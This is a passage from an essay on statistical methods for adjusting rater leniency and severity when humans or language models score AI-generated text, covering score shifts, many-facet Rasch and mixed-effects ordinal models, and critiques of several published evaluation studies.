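before subtracting it. For ten outputs this fraction is 0.71, so a rater who scores 0.5 too high on the set loses 0.36 rather than 0.5. The organiser needs a reasonable estimate of how much leniency varies in the pool, but even a rough one is better than trusting a handful of outputs completely. With 30 or more outputs, the choice makes little difference.

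More elaborate adjustments need more data. With 100 essays, Sunkavalli reduced the error to 154 by also matching each judge's spread to the human scores, but the improvement over the simple shift was too small to rule out chance. Matching the whole distribution, so that a judge's top tenth of scores corresponds to the humans' top tenth and so on, gave a larger error than the simple shift (178) because it fits the peculiarities of the 100 essays too closely.

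A good shift can still leave many wrong decisions about individual outputs. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest judges wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. After a shift based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. Wrong decisions fell by more than half but still affected about a quarter of the essays.

### When adjustment changes little

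Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that adjusting their human ratings barely changed their results. *FLUID* is a study of AI assistants that guide people through practical tasks such as making coffee. Three of the researchers rated, from 0 to 10, how appropriate it would be for an instructor to speak at each of 474 moments. They used the average ratings to choose a formula for scoring an assistant's timing.

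They then estimated how strict each rater was, using the main ratings and another 12 events from a calibration round. The adjusted averages correlated at 0.993 with the original ones, and the same formula still ranked first. Zhao and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because it involved so few raters and calibration events.

The raters differed in strictness, but adjusting their scores could change little because all three rated nearly every moment, with only seven of 1,422 ratings missing. If one rater is 0.6 points too lenient, the average for every moment rises by 0.2, and the moments stay in the same order. An organiser who has every rater score every item and wants to rank the items can expect adjustment to make little difference.

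Zhao and colleagues also counted a moment as acceptable if its average rating was at least 6, and compared these labels with the time windows they had defined for speaking. If the panel as a whole was too strict, some acceptable moments fell below 6, and readers could not tell this from the correlation of 0.993 between original and adjusted averages.

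## Adjusting scores with the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates output quality and rater severity together, from whatever overlap there is between raters, and treats scores as ordered categories rather than amounts. Unlike subtracting a constant from a rater's scores, it does not require a separate way to compare raters fairly, such as a calibration set, or assume that leniency adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale.

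The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) shows why overlap matters. It analyses a German writing test in which 18 raters scored different sets of essays on a scale from 2 to 5. Two raters had almost the same average, 3.45 and 3.48, so centring would have treated them as equally lenient. But one had received stronger essays than the other. The model estimated that their averages for a typical set of essays would be 3.15 and 3.94.

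### Scores as numbers or as ordered categories

Averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that nobody can verify this, because a Likert rating only establishes an order. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified it. Z-scores don't correct for unequal steps, because they multiply all of a rater's steps by the same factor.

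Average ratings can rank systems in the wrong order even if the steps between ratings are equal, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up. System X produces two answers worth 3.9 each, and system Y produces one worth 3.2 and one worth 4.2, so X is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.7. But X's answers both get a 4, while Y's get a 4 and a 5, so Y has the higher average rating, by 4.5 to 4.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this reversal happens whenever rounding favours the worse system by more than the true gap.

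They also tested the standard method on stories by GPT-3 models of four sizes. They expected people to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to find human stories and the largest model's about equally good. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two of these five expectations. All five held when people instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to another. This result supports the new method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the two methods also asked people different questions.

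In defence of averages, they reverse the order of two systems only when the true gap is less than one point and rounding favours the worse system. If both systems' answers are spread smoothly over several points of the scale, rounding up adds about half a point to each average and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. A Rasch model wouldn't correct the example above either, because the rater gave a 4 to both a 3.9 answer and a 3.2 answer, and no analysis of those four scores can recover the difference. The model helps when the steps of the scale are unequal or when raters place their cut-points differently.

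### The equation

Written in words, for two neighbouring scores k and k−1, the equation introduced earlier is:

log-odds of k over k−1 = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and their unit is the logit. Zero means that both scores are equally likely.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold are both 0. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, so the rater chooses the higher of the two scores with a probability of 0.82. For a rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, and the probability is 0.62.

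A one-logit gap between two raters always multiplies the odds by 2.7, but its effect on the average score varies. The table uses a five-point scale with invented thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Output quality | Average score from the lenient rater (−0.5) | Average score from the strict rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 3.74 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 4.57 |
| 6 | 4.97 | 4.92 |

The raters differ by 0.5 points on mid-quality outputs but by only 0.05 points on the best ones. Adjusting all of a rater's scores by the same amount can therefore overcorrect those near the top of the scale, whereas the model automatically accounts for the scale's upper limit.

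The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. In *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, Adams and Wu (2010) fitted the model to scores for children's writing on a six-level scale. The second-highest level covered 2.3 logits of quality, while two of the lower levels covered 3.8 and 3.9. A child near the top therefore needed a smaller improvement to gain a level. However, the thresholds fitted the data rather poorly.

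### How the software finds the numbers

Fitting the model means searching for the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that make the actual ratings most probable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the search starts with every quality, severity and difficulty at zero. The program calculates how probable the actual ratings are under the current values, adjusts all the values slightly to raise that probability, and repeats until 300 rounds pass without improvement. If one rater scores shared outputs lower than the others do, the search raises that rater's severity. Outputs that only this rater scored then get higher quality estimates.

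Quality and severity affect the rating probabilities only through their difference, so adding 1 to every quality and every severity changes none of the probabilities. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero, usually by making the severities average zero. Quality is then measured relative to a rater of average severity on the panel.

The raters also need to be linked by texts they score in common, directly or through other raters. Adams and Wu's 16 raters were linked because two of them, drawn at random, scored each of 8,296 scripts. Seven-eighths of the possible ratings were missing, but the model can be fitted without them. In the German test, the links across the whole panel depended on one rater, who rescored two essays from each of the other 17. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups, with no way to compare severity between them.

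An output that gets the top score from every rater on every criterion has no finite quality estimate, because a higher estimate always makes those scores more probable. Software has to add a correction or an extra assumption to produce a finite one. This is a problem when evaluating strong language models, which may get top scores on many outputs.

Most readers find logits hard to interpret, so analysts often convert each estimate into a fair average, the score expected from a rater of average severity. In the German test, fair averages correlated at 0.96 with ordinary averages, but using them would have changed the final level of 53 test takers, or 17 percent. One of them, scored by the two strictest raters, had an ordinary average of 4.33 and a fair average of 4.84, which would have raised the final level from 4 to 5.

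The Council of Europe text describes these changes as possibly preventing misclassifications. Some of the changes are less certain, because each person's estimate usually rested on six scores. Another person who moved up to level 5 was only 0.36 logits above the boundary, with a standard error of 0.83. The adjustment had probably removed a bias, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish which level that person deserved.

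If every rater scores every output on every criterion, the basic model ranks the outputs in the same order as their average scores, because the only information it uses about an output's quality is the total score. The model can still change the distances between outputs, which can change the average for a system whose outputs vary in quality.

### Checking whether a rater fits

Fit statistics show how well the model predicts a rater's scores. For each score, the analyst subtracts the expected score, divides by the standard deviation the model predicts, and squares the result. Outfit is the plain average of these squares. Infit is a weighted average that gives less weight to scores where the model predicts little variation, so a few very unexpected scores affect it less. Both should be close to 1. Common limits are 0.5 to 1.5, or more strictly 0.7 to 1.3.

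For the lenient rater in the table, an output of quality 0 has an expected score of 3.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If the rater gives it a 1, the squared standardized residual is about 10. One such score among 20 raises outfit to about 1.5 if the other 19 vary as much as expected.

A high value means that the rater is erratic or is responding to something the others missed, as with the pharmacist who alone noticed dangerous mistakes. A low value means that the scores are more predictable than they should be, perhaps because of centrality or halo, or because two raters conferred. Neither statistic measures leniency. The strictest rater of the German essays had an infit of 0.93, which gives some confidence in the model's correction of that rater's scores.

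The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally severe on every criterion, which is often too simple. In the German test, 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion departed noticeably from this assumption, whereas chance alone would produce about three. An analyst can add a term for each combination, but must have enough data to estimate it.

### Mixed-effects ordinal models

Mixed-effects ordinal models use a similar equation and are available in general statistical software. They treat the raters' severities as draws from a bell curve, whose width the software estimates. This pulls the severity estimate for a rater with few scores towards the average, as the partial shift does for a small calibration set. Treating outputs the same way gives a finite estimate even for an output that received only top scores. Many of these models compare the probability of scoring k or higher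 with that of scoring below k, instead of comparing neighbouring scores, but this usually makes little practical difference.

These models are useful for comparing language models mainly because the equation can include a term for the system that wrote each text. A single fit then gives the difference between two systems, with a standard error. Another term can let each rater's severity vary from system to system, so that the standard error reflects the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters.

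A panel of three raters provides very little information about how widely severity varies in the pool they came from. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider this variation difficult to estimate with about five raters, and recommend separate starting assumptions for each rater instead. Mixed-effects models can also produce severity estimates for groups of raters that scored no outputs in common, but these estimates depend on assuming that the groups are equally lenient on average or received equally good outputs. The software may not warn users of this dependence.

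To compare two or three systems with a dozen or more raters, I would usually choose a mixed-effects model. Rasch methods are better for diagnosing problems with individual raters and rating scales.

### The OpenAI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to OpenAI's news summaries, and the adjustment changed which system ranked first. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 ratings on the 7-point scale, covering 639 articles. The 19 systems were 17 language-model versions, human-written summaries, and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the four criteria.

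T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. After adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a 1.3-billion-parameter model also trained on human feedback scored higher than every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look better than they were, and that strict raters had made others look worse.

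I don't think their analysis establishes this. They fitted a separate model for each system, so the 19 sets of estimates may not share a zero point. Suppose two systems both have a true quality of 2, but one system's raters have an average severity of +1 and the other's have an average of −1. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, the estimated qualities are 1 and 3. The adjusted scores then still contain the difference in rater severity that the adjustment was meant to remove.

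The design may have prevented this, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they received. If the same raters scored every system in the same proportions, the zeros would roughly agree. But then constant leniency would also have cancelled out in the raw averages, leaving little for the model to correct. The new ranking would have to come from something else, such as raters being harsher towards particular systems. Separate fits can't fully measure that either, because if the whole panel is harsh towards one system, that system's model estimates a lower quality.

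Part of the change did not come from adjusting for raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a Rasch model without rater terms, the larger human-feedback model had already risen from third to second among the language models. Converting scores to logits can change a ranking by itself, because small differences in score near the top of the scale become large differences in logits. Suppose half of system A's outputs have a quality of 0 logits and half have a quality of 6, while all of system B's have a quality of 2. With the thresholds in the table above, a rater of average severity gives both systems an average score of 3.98, but A's average quality is 3 logits and B's is 2.

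Neither average is correct in every case. Logits measure how the odds of a higher score change, so they can differ widely between a nearly perfect summary and a perfect one, a difference a user may not care about. Comparing fair averages as well would show whether the ranking changed because of the adjustment for raters or because of the change of scale.

The data were also sparse for such a detailed model. If each rating comprises four scores, a system has about 1,330 scores on average. The model gives every rater separate thresholds on the 7-point scale, which makes 105 combinations of rater and score for each system. A rule of thumb in the Council of Europe text is at least 10 observations in each category, which would take 1,050 scores if they were spread evenly, but most raters seldom used the low scores. Only 371 summaries had more than one rater, so much of the linkage had to come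 from raters scoring different summaries of the same article, and those summaries may differ in quality.

The paper contradicts itself on centrality. It says that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds close together, and then that widely spread thresholds indicate centrality. The second statement is correct. With thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, a rater of average severity scores an output of quality 0 as 1 or 5 about 2 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if the thresholds are half as far apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the correct version when they analyse the raters, following Eckes and Jin's *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (2021), so the error doesn't affect their finding that one rater strongly favoured the middle. They acknowledge that thresholds can also look widely spread when there are few ratings.

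Their findings about individual raters are more convincing than the new ranking. Three raters were consistently lenient across systems and three others were mostly strict, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The authors call the study a "proof-of-concept".

A better test would fit all the summaries in one model, with one severity per rater, and then average the summaries' quality estimates for each system. This model doesn't need a separate term for the system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding one, but the software couldn't estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so raising the system's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A simpler check would compare the systems' raw averages using only the articles for which one rater scored all 19 summaries.

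### Comparing human raters with language models

Fitting separate models does no harm when the analyst only needs a correlation, because moving a scale's zero doesn't change the correlation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one model to the scores of eight human raters and another to those of 17 language models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, but the rank correlation was 0.69 when the comparison included just the three human experts and the seven larger language models. The choice of raters therefore mattered a great deal, even after the adjustment for severity.

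The study also measured how far scores remained from the Rasch model's predictions. For the human raters, the typical error on a single score was 0.89 points on a five-point scale, so most of the unreliability in individual ratings remained. Humans and language models also tended to have trouble with different summaries. By the size of these errors, factual consistency was harder for the language models to judge, and coherence was harder for the humans. Correcting a language model's severity is therefore not enough to make it interchangeable with a human rater.

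Comparing severity itself requires putting the raters on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate human-written social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They anchored the scale by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values from an earlier study with 11,143 human annotators, then estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human did.

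The same method would suit an evaluation that runs for several months. The organiser could fix the quality of each text in a calibration set at its first estimate to place later raters on the same scale.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found faulty scales that an agreement statistic had not revealed. For a question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha among the language models was 0.76, which looks good, but the thresholds were out of order. When a score has a lower threshold than the score below it, the lower score is never the most likely one at any level of quality, so analysts usually merge it with a neighbour. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, one model's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores fell by almost half, so severity can depend on question order as well as the rater.

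### Raters who change as they work

The basic model assumes that each rater's severity and consistency stay the same throughout. Mignemi and colleagues relax this in two ways. They let the severity applied to one item depend on the quality of the item before it:

average extra severity = carry-over × quality of the previous item

If a rater's carry-over is 0.2, the rater is on average 0.4 more severe on an item that follows one of quality 2, and 0.4 more lenient on an item that follows one of quality −2. This is the contrast effect described earlier. If the carry-over were negative, scores would shift towards the previous item instead.

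Mignemi and colleagues also multiply the whole right-hand side of the Rasch equation by a number that measures how sharply raters distinguish good items from bad ones. This number can rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire, which is different from drift in severity. They apply the model to judgments of smells and to assessments of healthcare professionals, so its value for AI text is untested. To use it, an organiser needs to record the order in which each rater scored the outputs, which is easy to do.

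A simpler way to handle a known change, such as retraining halfway through, is to treat the person as two raters, one before the change and one after. Both must then be linked to the rest of the panel.

Severity can also depend on the score at stake. For example, a rater may be strict only about the step from fail to pass. A single severity value would misrepresent this rater, who is no stricter than anyone else about most scores. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, adds a term to the model for this kind of severity and finds that such differences affect pass-fail decisions.

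### When the model is worth using

The model is most useful when many raters have scored overlapping but unequal sets of outputs and there is no calibration set, especially if individual results depend on a pass mark. It is also useful for large rating operations that will keep their raters and can act on its diagnoses of them.

The many-facet Rasch model adds little if each rater scored the same number of outputs from every system and the organiser only wants to know which system is better. Raw averages are enough for that, and readers can check them easily. With three raters and a good calibration set, it is usually enough to add or subtract a constant from each rater's scores.

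The model can't compare disconnected raters, and it can't estimate anyone's thresholds well from scores that are nearly all 5s. The Council of Europe text suggests at least 30 observations for each rater and 10 for each score, which is enough for usable but not precise estimates. An organiser with less data can have all raters share one set of thresholds. This leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, but the model can then no longer measure centrality.

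The work required depends on how much of the method an organiser adopts. Sachdeva and Boudol warn of "substantial overhead", but they count defining the quality to be measured and designing the questions as part of this, and any careful evaluation should do both anyway. If the ratings are already in a table with one row per score and columns for the rater, output, system and criterion, fitting a basic model may take an afternoon, and checking it takes longer. If the adjusted ranking differs from the raw one, the organiser should publish both and find out which raters, outputs or assumptions caused the difference before choosing a winner.
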